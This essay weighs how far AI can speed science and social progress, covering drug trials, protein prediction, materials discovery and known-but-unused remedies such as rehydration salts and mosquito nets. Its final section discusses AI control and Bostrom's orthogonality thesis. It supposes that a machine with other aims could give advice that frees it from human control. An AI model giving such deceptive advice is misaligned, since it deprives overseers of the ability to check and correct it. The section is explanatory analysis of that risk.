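Jones's model has a fixed list of tasks, so it allows for experiments to become faster or cheaper, but not for better reasoning to make some of them unnecessary. If experiments are the only slow step left, halving the number needed will double the speed of progress. How many experiments reasoning can replace depends on the field. In particle physics, where Amodei thinks data is the main shortage, researchers can't use better reasoning to choose between theories that predict the same result in every experiment done so far.

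People who expect faster progress can also question the estimates of θ. The estimates from research teams cover only the range of ability found in people, and a formula that fits this range may fail when one input grows a millionfold. Human teams also lose time explaining things to each other, which a single system doing every task might avoid. Demirer and colleagues partly answer this objection, since they studied real AI tools and still found that stages depended strongly on one another. But those tools passed the work on to people, so we don't yet know how strongly tasks would depend on one another if machines did nearly all of them.

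Jones suggests measuring this directly. In PaperBench, a test from 2025, AI systems try to reproduce 20 machine learning papers, which the test's designers divided into 8,316 separately graded tasks. Researchers could improve or worsen the work on some of these tasks and see how much the final result changed. This would give a value of θ for machines, at least in one field.

A LessWrong critic asks in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* how anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or get round most of the bottlenecks Amodei describes. The challenge is fair, particularly where the bottleneck is a shortage of equipment or workers.

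Running experiments in parallel helps less when one step has to wait for another. If a project needs ten month-long experiments, and each depends on the result of the one before, it will take at least ten months however many robots the laboratory owns. Amodei thinks most of biology's major discoveries don't depend on each other in this way, so researchers could pursue many at once. But each discovery would still need its own tests, which may include a clinical trial that follows patients for five years.

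## Medicine and materials: from a machine's answer to a working product

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, has already greatly sped up one slow step in biology by predicting the shapes of proteins, the molecules that carry out most tasks in living cells. A protein is a chain of units called amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years, because researchers have to produce and purify enough of the protein, and any stage can fail. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reported in 2021 that only 35 per cent of human proteins had any measured structure, and many of those structures covered just a fragment of the protein.

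AlphaFold compares a protein's amino acid sequence with those of related proteins. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution, so the comparison gives clues to the protein's shape. The program predicts a position for every atom except hydrogen and gives a confidence score for each part of the chain.

In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold in CASP14, a contest in which programs predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein backbone, against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so AlphaFold's typical error was less than the width of an atom. On 3,144 protein chains whose measured structures were released after AlphaFold was trained,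 the median error was 1.46 ångströms.

This success depended on decades of laboratory work. Researchers had measured the structures of about 100,000 proteins, and AlphaFold learned from them. Most questions in medicine have no comparable collection of right answers.

### What a structure leaves out

Many drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein and stop it from working. The protein's structure shows a drug designer where the pockets are and what might fit them, but not whether blocking the protein would help a patient or whether the molecule would reach the right organ without damaging the liver.

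Proteins also move, and a drug may need to bind a shape that the predicted structure does not include. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (2026) suggests that structure prediction was good enough for rentosertib, a drug for scarred lungs, because its target protein mostly keeps one shape that a drug can bind.

### The drug pipeline

Buntz (2025), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*, gives 10 to 15 years as the typical time to develop a drug. Researchers first choose a target, usually a protein, then find a molecule that affects it and test the molecule in cells and animals. Trials in people follow. The table uses averages for 2011 to 2020 from BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade association:

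| Stage | Main question | Average time | Drugs that pass | Remaining from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe enough to continue? | 2.3 years | 52% | 52 |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work in patients? | 3.6 years | 29% | 15 |
| Phase 3 | Does it work in a large controlled trial? | 3.3 years | 58% | 9 |
| Review | Will the regulator approve it? | 1.3 years | 91% | 8 |

Estimates of the cost per approved drug range from about $1 billion to more than $2.5 billion. They include the money spent on drugs that failed.

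Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, 5 of them spent on discovery. If AI made discovery instant, development would take 7 years, about 1.7 times faster. By BIO's averages, trials and review alone take 10.5 years, so eliminating the same 5 years of discovery would cut the total from 15.5 years to 10.5, only about 1.5 times faster.

Now suppose everything takes as long as before, but the share of drugs that get from phase 1 to approval doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. Companies would then have to test 5 drugs for each approval instead of 10, halving the number of trials per approved drug.

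A higher success rate may matter more than faster discovery, because the supply of patients, hospitals and money limits how many trials can run. If 500 drugs enter trials each year, raising the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent would increase the number of new drugs from 50 to 100 a year. Faster discovery would make the drugs entering trials newer but would not increase their number. The main exception is an emergency such as a new epidemic, when trials cannot start until a candidate drug is discovered.

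Most of the room for improvement is in phase 2. Doubling its pass rate from 29 to 58 per cent would double the overall success rate from 8 to about 16 per cent, while approving every drug that reached review would raise it only to 9. Drugs often fail in phase 2 because the target matters less to the disease than researchers thought. Choosing better targets could therefore help more than designing better molecules for the same ones.

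There is little evidence yet that AI raises the phase 2 success rate. In an early count in 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues found that about 40 per cent of AI-discovered drugs passed, but only about ten had completed the phase. At the usual rate of 29 per cent, four or more drugs out of ten would still pass by chance about a third of the time.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. Existing drugs slow the disease but don't reverse it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how a predictive AI program identified TNIK, a protein that helps drive scarring, as the drug's target. A generative AI program then proposed molecules to block it. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that these molecules had to form a particular chemical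 bond inside TNIK's pocket and fill its deepest part.

Getting from the target to a candidate ready for safety tests took about 18 months. After a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people, researchers in China ran a phase 2a trial, a small early test in patients. They randomly assigned 71 patients to four roughly equal groups. For 12 weeks, three groups took different doses and the fourth took a placebo, and all could stay on their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects included liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium.

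The effect on the lungs was promising. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. But each group had only about 18 patients, so a 360-millilitre change in one patient would move the group's average by 20 millilitres. The trial was also far too short to show whether patients lived longer.

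A larger trial, now under way, will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks (Insilico Medicine, *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026). The company gave the first patient a dose in September. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 "under favorable conditions" (Insilico Medicine, 2026). This last stage alone would therefore take at least twice as long as the 18 months in which AI helped to find the drug.

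### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis from the Japanese company Takeda, is much closer to approval. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update* reports that its two main phase 3 trials enrolled 1,801 patients and compared the drug with a placebo and an existing pill, Otezla. After 16 weeks, about 70 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin. On the scalp, which is hard to treat, 77 and 74 per cent of zasocitinib patients in the two trials had that result, compared with 42 and 30 per cent on Otezla and 7 and 13 per cent on placebo.

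In a separate trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35 per cent of patients, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, a rival pill from Bristol Myers Squibb. America's Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted Takeda's application for priority review and aims to decide in the first quarter of 2027. European regulators are also reviewing the drug.

AI's contribution to Takeda's psoriasis pill is harder to determine than its contribution to rentosertib. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* calls the drug AI-designed but doesn't explain how AI was used. Nimbus Therapeutics, which sold the drug to Takeda for $4 billion, had worked with Schrödinger, a company best known for software that uses physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind. Sotyktu blocks the same protein, TYK2, so computers seem to have helped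 chemists find a better molecule for a known target.

The drug with the proven target has stronger evidence than the one with the more original AI contribution, which could still fail. Both were designed years ago, so neither is a test of the AI models of 2026. A drug that entered phase 1 at the end of 2026 and took the average time would reach patients in about 2037.

### The enzyme dispute

Anthropic has used Claude at a much earlier stage of biology, to look for natural systems that might one day become tools. On 23 September 2026 the company announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 AI agents had spent 21 hours searching more than 200,000 versions of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*

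Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists had asked for "interesting new examples" of the enzyme. The agents picked 3,500 and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to an odd-looking version of the enzyme. The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, and Amodei wrote that the system might be a new way to edit genes.

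Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had studied the same system for four years and had seen the crucial pattern more than a year earlier. The group had not published its work, but had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026)

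No evidence has emerged that Mestre's work reached Claude. But Anthropic did not describe its exact prompts, so outsiders can't easily judge how much guidance Claude had. If Anthropic's account is right, Claude did in a day what would take an experienced scientist weeks or months, though Mestre's group had apparently found the pattern without Claude.

The dispute over credit has distracted from how preliminary the finding is. Nobody knows what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told reporters that the results were very interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing. Even CRISPR took about 25 years to go from discovery to editing tool.

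### GNoME's predicted crystals

Materials science has an even larger gap between candidates and products. In November 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its program GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. New crystals could lead to better batteries or solar cells.

*A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025) describes the method, in which a neural network estimates the energies of possible crystals and a slower calculation based on quantum physics checks the promising ones. The results then go into the network's training data for the next round. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into other known crystals. Just under 385,000 of the predictions met this standard and went into a public database.

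Two experimental chemists examined ten of its entries, drawn at random, and found that all ten closely resembled known crystals (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*). Much of the problem is that the physics calculation assumes absolute zero, where two similar metals such as terbium and samarium can settle into separate, orderly positions and make what looks like a new crystal. Chemists make most such compounds in hot furnaces, where the two metals would almost certainly mix at random, so the result would be a minor variation on a known compound.

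Some predictions would be useless even if correct. About 42,000 entries, or 11 per cent of the database, contain radioactive elements such as actinium, of which a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram. Cheetham and Seshadri thought the methods promising but found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. DeepMind said it stood by all the claims in its paper, Silicon Republic reports. Their disagreement is partly about what counts as a discovery, since a structure can be missing from every database and predicted to be stable but still be of no interest to a chemist.

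Later work has tried to predict which of the crystals people could make. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) applied a machine-learning model to 554,054 of GNoME's structures, a slightly broader set, and predicted that 347,833 of them could be made, though that prediction also needs testing. It also found 17 that chemists had recently made. *From prediction to realization* similarly reports that, across the whole field, millions of structures have been predicted but only several hundred have been made.

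### What A-Lab made

A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley, was built to speed up the testing. Its robots mix and heat powders, then measure how the product scatters X-rays. Software is used to compare the measured pattern with the expected one, determine whether the attempt worked, and select another recipe if it didn't. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and they described the compounds as new.

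Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each product and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known compounds with their metals mixed at random, the same problem that affected GNoME's predictions. Very different arrangements of atoms can scatter X-rays in nearly the same way, and the software checked for signs of success without properly ruling out known compounds or mixtures of them.

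A-Lab's developers rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues confirm 36 of 40 successes and call the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which leaves 36 compounds from 57 targets, or 63 per cent. They explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science.

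A-Lab still made dozens of specified compounds in under three weeks with very little human help, which would be valuable if the targets were worth making. The mistakes came in identifying what it had made. A-Lab had no way to check the identity of an unfamiliar powder as the Lean kernel checks a mathematical proof.

### When candidates are cheap

At A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 314 years to attempt every entry in GNoME's database. Three hundred laboratories could do it in about a year, but they would mostly make variations on known compounds. Making a compound also doesn't show that it conducts electricity well or survives a thousand charging cycles.

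AI can reduce this burden if it gets better at rejecting bad candidates. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 candidates are useful, so that a laboratory choosing at random has to test about 1,000 to find one. If a program keeps 90 of the useful candidates and 5 per cent of the useless ones, the laboratory has 5,085 left and needs about 56 tests for each useful one. If the program keeps only 1 per cent of the useless ones, the laboratory needs about 12. Adding another million candidates of the same quality would not change the number of tests needed for each useful one.

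But a program can learn to reject bad candidates only from reliable results, including those from failed experiments. *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* (Smit and Garcia, 2026) argues that AI can't work in materials science as it has with text and images, because there is too little data and compounds are too hard to make. It proposes combining AI with chemists' understanding. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) is more hopeful. It accepts that most models still generate physically unrealistic structures, but expects that combining them with automated laboratories could cut discovery times from years to days. A-Lab makes this plausible for powders that robots can mix and heat, though it is much less plausible for a battery that has to last ten years.

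### Could trials go faster?

Optimists reply that testing medicines doesn't have to take as long as it does now. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly, and that better drugs would need less testing. The statistics support him. To have a good chance (80 per cent) of detecting a drug's benefit, a trial needs roughly

patients per group = 16 × (s ÷ d)²

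Here d is the average benefit and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much patients differ from one another. If the benefit is a fifth of the standard deviation, each group needs 400 patients, and doubling the benefit reduces that to 100. Better drugs would therefore make trials smaller, cheaper and more likely to succeed.

However well a drug works, its trials must include enough patients to detect rare side effects. If a side effect harms one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients for a 95 per cent chance that it appears at least once. Takeda's application draws on nearly 3,000. A larger benefit also does not shorten a trial that has to follow each patient for a year to find out whether the benefit lasts.

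Surrogate measures could shorten such trials. A surrogate is a measure doctors can take early in place of the outcome patients care about, such as the amount of virus in the blood instead of survival. The FDA has approved drugs on this basis since the 1990s. It worked well for HIV, but it can also go badly wrong. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because suppressing them seemed a sensible surrogate for preventing sudden death. A controlled trial found that patients on two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo.

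AI might find better surrogates by combining thousands of measurements from each patient. Insilico reports that rentosertib lowered patients' "biological age" on six measures. But researchers still have to check whether people with lower scores live longer or stay healthier, and the first such check takes as long as the trial the surrogate is meant to replace. After that, other trials could use the same surrogate, which might save a lot of time in the long run.

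Regulators and companies could also remove delays that have nothing to do with biology. Buntz reports Anthropic's claim that the drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time needed to write up a clinical study from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Even if that is accurate, ten weeks is less than 2 per cent of a 12-year project. The FDA's priority review normally saves about four months.

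Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence that larger time savings are possible. The first went from the virus's genetic sequence to authorised use in less than a year. Companies overlapped stages that they normally run one after another, governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators examined data as it arrived. People could make the same decisions about money and risk for other diseases without waiting for AI. The trials also finished quickly because the virus was spreading so fast that enough volunteers caught it within months. Alzheimer's disease develops over many years, so a trial of a drug to prevent it would take much longer.

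## Problems that persist although solutions are known

Millions of people go without treatments that doctors have trusted for decades. Some critics conclude that a lack of intelligence was never the problem. In *AI Won't Solve Humanity's Problems*, the writer Caitlin Johnstone (2026) argues that people have had for generations the technology and resources to solve all their major problems, and that those with money and power prevent it. She was replying to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who had promised that superintelligence would improve everyone's life.

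Johnstone has a case for some problems, but "all" is too strong. Nobody knows how to cure Alzheimer's disease, so a kinder government couldn't cure it either. Economists and planners made a more careful version of Johnstone's argument about fifty years ago.

### The Moon and the ghetto

After 1969, Americans often asked why a country that could land men on the Moon could not fix its slums. The economist Richard Nelson took up the question in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977). Everyone could agree on what counted as success for the Moon programme, and hardly anyone had to live differently because of it. People who wanted to improve the slums disagreed about the goal and often didn't know what would work, and many possible remedies threatened somebody's interests.

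Nelson (2011), in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, attributes the persistence of such problems largely to ignorance. He contrasts medicine, where researchers have learned to prevent or cure many diseases, with schooling, where methods have hardly improved. He also lists global warming among the problems that need new technology. His explanation, unlike Johnstone's, implies that greater intelligence could help a lot.

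Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, were more pessimistic. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) they called the problems of social policy "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil. They gave ten features of a wicked problem, including these:

- Nobody can state it fully in advance. Poverty may be a matter of low income, bad schools or poor health, and each description suggests a different remedy.
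- It has no natural end. Planners stop when they run out of time or money.
- Solutions are better or worse, never simply right or wrong, and the people affected judge them differently.
- The consequences go on for years, so no test is final.
- Every attempt counts. A city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then take it away again.
- It is usually a symptom of some other problem.

Rittel and Webber called the opposite kind of problem "tame", and their examples included solving an equation and finding checkmate in five moves. Machines have improved fastest at these tasks. Several of the listed features mean that there is no way to check a solution. AlphaGo Zero could learn from millions of finished games in a few days, while a city might try one new housing policy in a decade, and people might still disagree about its results in the next.

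Calling a problem wicked can also make people give up too early, because a wicked problem often has tame parts. For example, children in American cities used to breathe in lead from petrol, which harmed their brains. Governments could ban leaded petrol without first agreeing on what poverty is.

Known solutions go unused for at least four reasons: nobody delivers them, nobody pays for them, some people would lose from them or want something else, or people don't trust whoever offers them. Greater intelligence would help with some of these obstacles much more than with others.

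### Salt, sugar and water

Diarrhoea kills mainly by dehydration, and the treatment is a drink of clean water, salts and sugar. In 1971 the Indian doctor Dilip Mahalanabis gave it to cholera patients in a refugee camp, and the death rate fell from about 30 per cent to under 4 per cent. The Lancet called the treatment potentially the most important medical advance of the twentieth century (Our World in Data, 2026).

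Diarrhoea still killed about 374,000 children under five in 2024, according to UNICEF's *Market update*. UNICEF estimates that oral rehydration salts, together with zinc tablets that shorten the illness, could prevent up to 93 per cent of diarrhoea deaths if every child got them.

Delivery can improve, as it has in Zambia. Simon Berry co-founded a scheme there that put the salts and zinc in one pack. Local firms made the pack, and shops and clinics distributed it. Berry's *More than half of under-5 deaths could be prevented* reports that the share of children treated with both rose from under 1 per cent in 2012 to 38 per cent in 2024. He claims only that the scheme contributed to this rise.

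Suppose the treatment prevents 93 per cent of deaths among the children who get it. If 38 per cent of children get it, and they face the same risk as the others, it prevents about 35 per cent of all the deaths. A perfect medicine given to the same children would prevent 38 per cent, while doubling coverage of the existing treatment to 76 per cent would prevent about 71 per cent. At this stage, a cleverer chemist could therefore prevent very few more deaths by improving the medicine, unless the new one were also easier to deliver.

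### Who pays for malaria

The World Health Organization estimates that malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them young children in Africa. A mosquito net costs about $2 and protects two people, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap* (2026), though that price excludes distribution. Many families who need nets can't afford even that, and people in rich countries don't catch malaria at home.

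Most African malaria programmes therefore depend on foreign donors, who can withdraw funding. The United States abruptly ended much of its support in 2025. allAfrica's *Southern Africa* reports that the Global Fund, the main international funder, cut its allocations to countries for 2026 to 2028 by an average of 18 per cent. Programmes have handed out fewer nets, and cases have risen in Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda. Severe floods also contributed to the rise in Mozambique.

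Kenya's health minister says the country needs 17.7 billion shillings a year for its malaria strategy and has 2.66 billion, or 15 per cent, according to KBC's *Progress against malaria*. Even so, confirmed cases fell by 34 per cent between 2023 and the year to September 2026. Burkina Faso did better still. allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026) says deaths there fell by 44 per cent in a year, from about 3,500 to just under 2,000. (It also says deaths of young children fell by almost 60 per cent, but its own figures, 2,200 and 1,300, give a fall of about 41 per cent.)

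These successes suggest that existing tools could prevent many more deaths if somebody paid for them. But the parasite is becoming resistant to the drugs and mosquitoes to the insecticides, so people will need new ones just to maintain the current level of protection. AI could help a good deal by making research cheaper, which would make it easier to justify developing drugs for patients who can't pay much.

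### Carbon taxes in Washington State

More than 3,500 economists signed a statement in 2019 calling a carbon tax the most cost-effective way to cut emissions on the scale needed. Voters in Washington State had already rejected such a tax twice.

The 2016 proposal would have returned the money to the public by cutting other taxes. Some environmental groups opposed it because they wanted to spend the money on clean energy, and it lost by 59 per cent to 41. The 2018 proposal would have spent the money largely as those groups wanted. Its opponents, mainly oil companies, raised more than $30 million, and it lost by about 57 per cent to 43.

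A better economist could have estimated each plan's cost more precisely, but no calculation can determine whether taxpayers or clean energy projects deserve the money, because that depends on what people value. The oil companies probably understood the tax very well, which is why they paid to stop it.

Such conflicts don't always last. In 2021 the state's legislature capped emissions and let companies trade permits, which also puts a price on carbon. When opponents tried to repeal the law in 2024, 62 per cent of voters chose to keep it. Climate science had changed little in the meantime, but the policy was designed differently.

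### Measles and distrust

Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others if nobody around them is immune. An outbreak shrinks only if each patient infects fewer than one person on average. If each would otherwise infect 12, more than 11 people in 12, or about 92 per cent, must be immune. Two doses of vaccine protect 97 per cent of people, according to UA.News' *WHO reports historically low global measles mortality*. About 95 per cent of people therefore have to be vaccinated (0.92 ÷ 0.97).

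If one family in ten refuses vaccination, outbreaks can continue however well scientists improve the vaccine, because even a perfect vaccine would protect only 90 per cent of people, and stopping outbreaks requires 92 per cent.

The United States lost its status as a country free of continuous measles transmission on 17 November 2026, and had recorded 6,039 cases for the year by 24 November, according to Libnanews' *Rougeole*. Mexico and Bolivia lost the same status that month. American health authorities cited in Xinhua's *Why is measles making a global comeback?* (2026) say that declining trust in health institutions has made it harder to maintain confidence in routine vaccination.

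Distrust explains the American outbreaks better than it explains the worldwide shortfall. Africanews' *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of children in high-income countries got a first dose in 2025, but only 69 per cent in low-income countries. Eight in ten unimmunised children live in WHO's African or Eastern Mediterranean regions, where war and distance are often larger obstacles than distrust. UNICEF's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026) reports that 85 per cent of infants completed their basic course against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough in 2025, and that coverage has stayed in the same narrow range since 2009.

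### Do better reasoners agree more?

Many people hope that clearer thinking would at least end disputes about facts. A well-known experiment seemed to show the opposite. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, showed American adults the results of an invented study. In one version, the study compared cities that had banned people from carrying hidden handguns with cities that had not:

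| Cities | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column and had to say whether the ban was associated with more or less crime. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* explains that a common mistake is to compare only 223 with 107 and conclude that the ban made things worse. The percentages show that cities with a ban did better. Other participants got the same numbers with the two headings swapped, so the right answer favoured opponents of gun control. The rest got the numbers as results for a skin cream, which has no political meaning.

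Of the 1,111 participants, 59 per cent gave the wrong answer. Participants with the best scores on a separate test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, got the skin cream problem right 75 per cent of the time but the gun problem only 57 per cent. Kahan and colleagues also found that people whose politics matched the right answer were more likely to give it than people whose politics didn't, by 25 percentage points among less numerate people and 45 points among highly numerate people.

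Kahan and colleagues argue that one person's opinion about guns has no effect on crime but can lose that person friends. People who are good with numbers therefore check an unwelcome answer carefully and accept a welcome one quickly. If this is right, a public with better reasoning skills could be more divided. They add that very few factual questions become political in this way. For example, Americans don't split along party lines over whether antibiotics work.

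The most surprising part of the result has mostly failed to replicate. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. One of the original researchers had agreed beforehand that the sample was representative enough. People were still 9.3 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped just as much when the answer didn't suit them. The paper lists ten earlier replications, of which one succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results.

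Other evidence still supports Kahan. In a 2020 survey of 1,267 Americans, political differences over Covid-19 were larger among people with higher cognitive ability, according to PsyPost's *study finds coronavirus related polarization is stronger*. But holding a partisan opinion is different from misreading a table. Cleverer people may follow more political news and so know better what their side thinks.

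Making the evidence easier to read seems to help. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) used a similar table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced biased answers only slightly, but showing people the percentages reduced them substantially. An AI that does the arithmetic for everyone could therefore remove some disagreements.

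We should not expect it to remove most of them. Participants in these experiments had no reason to doubt the numbers, but people in a real dispute often distrust whoever produced the numbers, and they might distrust an AI company too. People who agree on how a gun ban affects crime can also still disagree about how much crime reduction would justify the ban. The persuasion experiments found that AI can change people's minds, but most of that effect faded within months.

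### When a discovery gets round the politics

Optimists can reply that a good enough discovery makes agreement less necessary. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent during the 2010s. In 2024 Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of them, mostly because households and factory owners wanted to escape expensive and unreliable grid power. This did not require most buyers to care about the climate or any government to pass a carbon tax.

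Early political support helped make solar panels cheap. German subsidies created much of the first large market, and Chinese governments supported the factories that brought the price down. A few countries paid for this, but the whole world got the lower price. If AI found a comparably cheap way to store electricity for months or make cement without emissions, some of the hardest arguments about climate policy might largely disappear.

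Smallpox is an even better example for the optimists, though a complicated one. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, yet the disease killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. A WHO campaign that began in earnest in 1967 wiped it out in about ten years, for around $300 million. Delivery had become much easier thanks to freeze-dried vaccine, which could survive tropical heat, and a forked needle, which used about a quarter as much vaccine and took very little training. Health workers also learned to find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it, instead of trying to reach everybody.

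The inventions were not enough on their own, because the campaign also needed money and cooperation between Cold War rivals. But they made delivery easier, and an AI could look for more inventions of that kind, such as a measles vaccine that needs no refrigerator or injection.

The present measles vaccine has done great good despite its obstacles. WHO's *Historic low in measles deaths, but immunization gaps threaten progress* (2026) puts measles deaths in 2025 at 72,000, 91 per cent fewer than in 2000. A cheap discovery can save millions of lives even when a large minority of people never receive it.

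### Trials in clinics and classrooms

AI could also help deliver known solutions by doing work for which poorer countries have too few trained people. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, tested this with OpenAI in 2025. A program based on one of OpenAI's models read the notes that clinicians typed during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and only some of the clinicians had the program. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the program made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

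That is encouraging, with some reservations. OpenAI helped run the study of its own product, and there was no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. Clinicians at first ignored more than a third of the most serious warnings, but the share fell to about a fifth after Penda coached them and followed up on their use of the program, so even this solution needed people to put it into practice.

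*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, World Bank, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Benin City, Nigeria. For six weeks, secondary school pupils practised English with a chatbot in after-school sessions guided by teachers. These pupils scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than other pupils on a final test, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. The test also covered AI knowledge and computer skills, and the gain in English alone was smaller. The other pupils got no extra lessons, so some of the benefit probably came from the additional hours with a teacher.

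The best evidence on conflicts over values concerns mediation. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) had small groups of British people write down their opinions on divisive issues. A language model then drafted a statement that each group might accept and revised it in response to the group's criticism. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. However, nobody had money or a job at stake. Better wording is unlikely to win over an oil company facing a carbon tax, but a machine that could search thousands of ways to share out the revenue might find one that more of the other parties would accept.

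### Who receives the gains

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2 per cent of the value of their inventions, and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. If AI follows the same pattern, its owners could become very rich and the public would still get most of the benefit. A few companies with no close competitors might keep much more, and their power would then be a separate concern.

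Lower prices also help only people who can afford them. From 1996, combinations of drugs turned HIV from a fatal infection into one that people could live with, at a cost of more than $10,000 per patient per year. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a version for $350 a year. Even that was too much for most African patients, and treatment spread widely only after foreign governments began to pay for it. In 2004, eight years after researchers had found an effective treatment, about 2 million people a year were still dying of AIDS.

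*Science Policy in Its Social Context* (Sarewitz, Foladori and colleagues) attributes part of the gap between what science promises and what it delivers to decisions that ignore social conditions. Researchers or their funders also choose whose problems to work on. The two AI-assisted drugs furthest along in development treat lung scarring and psoriasis, which insurers in rich countries will pay to treat. If research became much cheaper, it would be worth developing drugs for poorer patients too. Governments and donors would still have to buy those drugs for the poorest patients, and they currently don't buy enough $2 mosquito nets.

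## Whose goals the intelligence serves, and what harm it can do

An AI that could design a cheap malaria vaccine will do so only if somebody sets it to work on malaria and it pursues that goal as intended. People who expect greater intelligence to solve human problems assume, usually without saying so, that the machines will work on those problems, for ends that people would accept.

Good thought that people badly needed an ultraintelligent machine and that it might not obey them. He wrote that the first one would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that so few people outside science fiction made this point. Gizmodo notes that writers who quote the passage nearly always drop the condition. They also drop the opening sentence of his paper, "The survival of man depends on the early construction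 of an ultraintelligent machine."

The condition assumes that people would learn how to control the machine by asking it. That works only if the machine is already honest, because a machine with other aims could give sensible-sounding advice that left it free of their control. People would need an independent way to check the advice before relying on it.

### Ability and goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes the standard argument that intelligence does not bring good aims. Its orthogonality thesis holds that a machine's intelligence puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have, a final goal being one pursued for its own sake. A brilliant machine could have counting the grains of sand on one island as its only final goal. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, which is useful whatever the end is.

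Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. One of his examples is AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's formula. AIXI maximises whatever reward it receives, so a designer could replace a reward for curing patients with a reward for infecting them without changing the rest of the agent.

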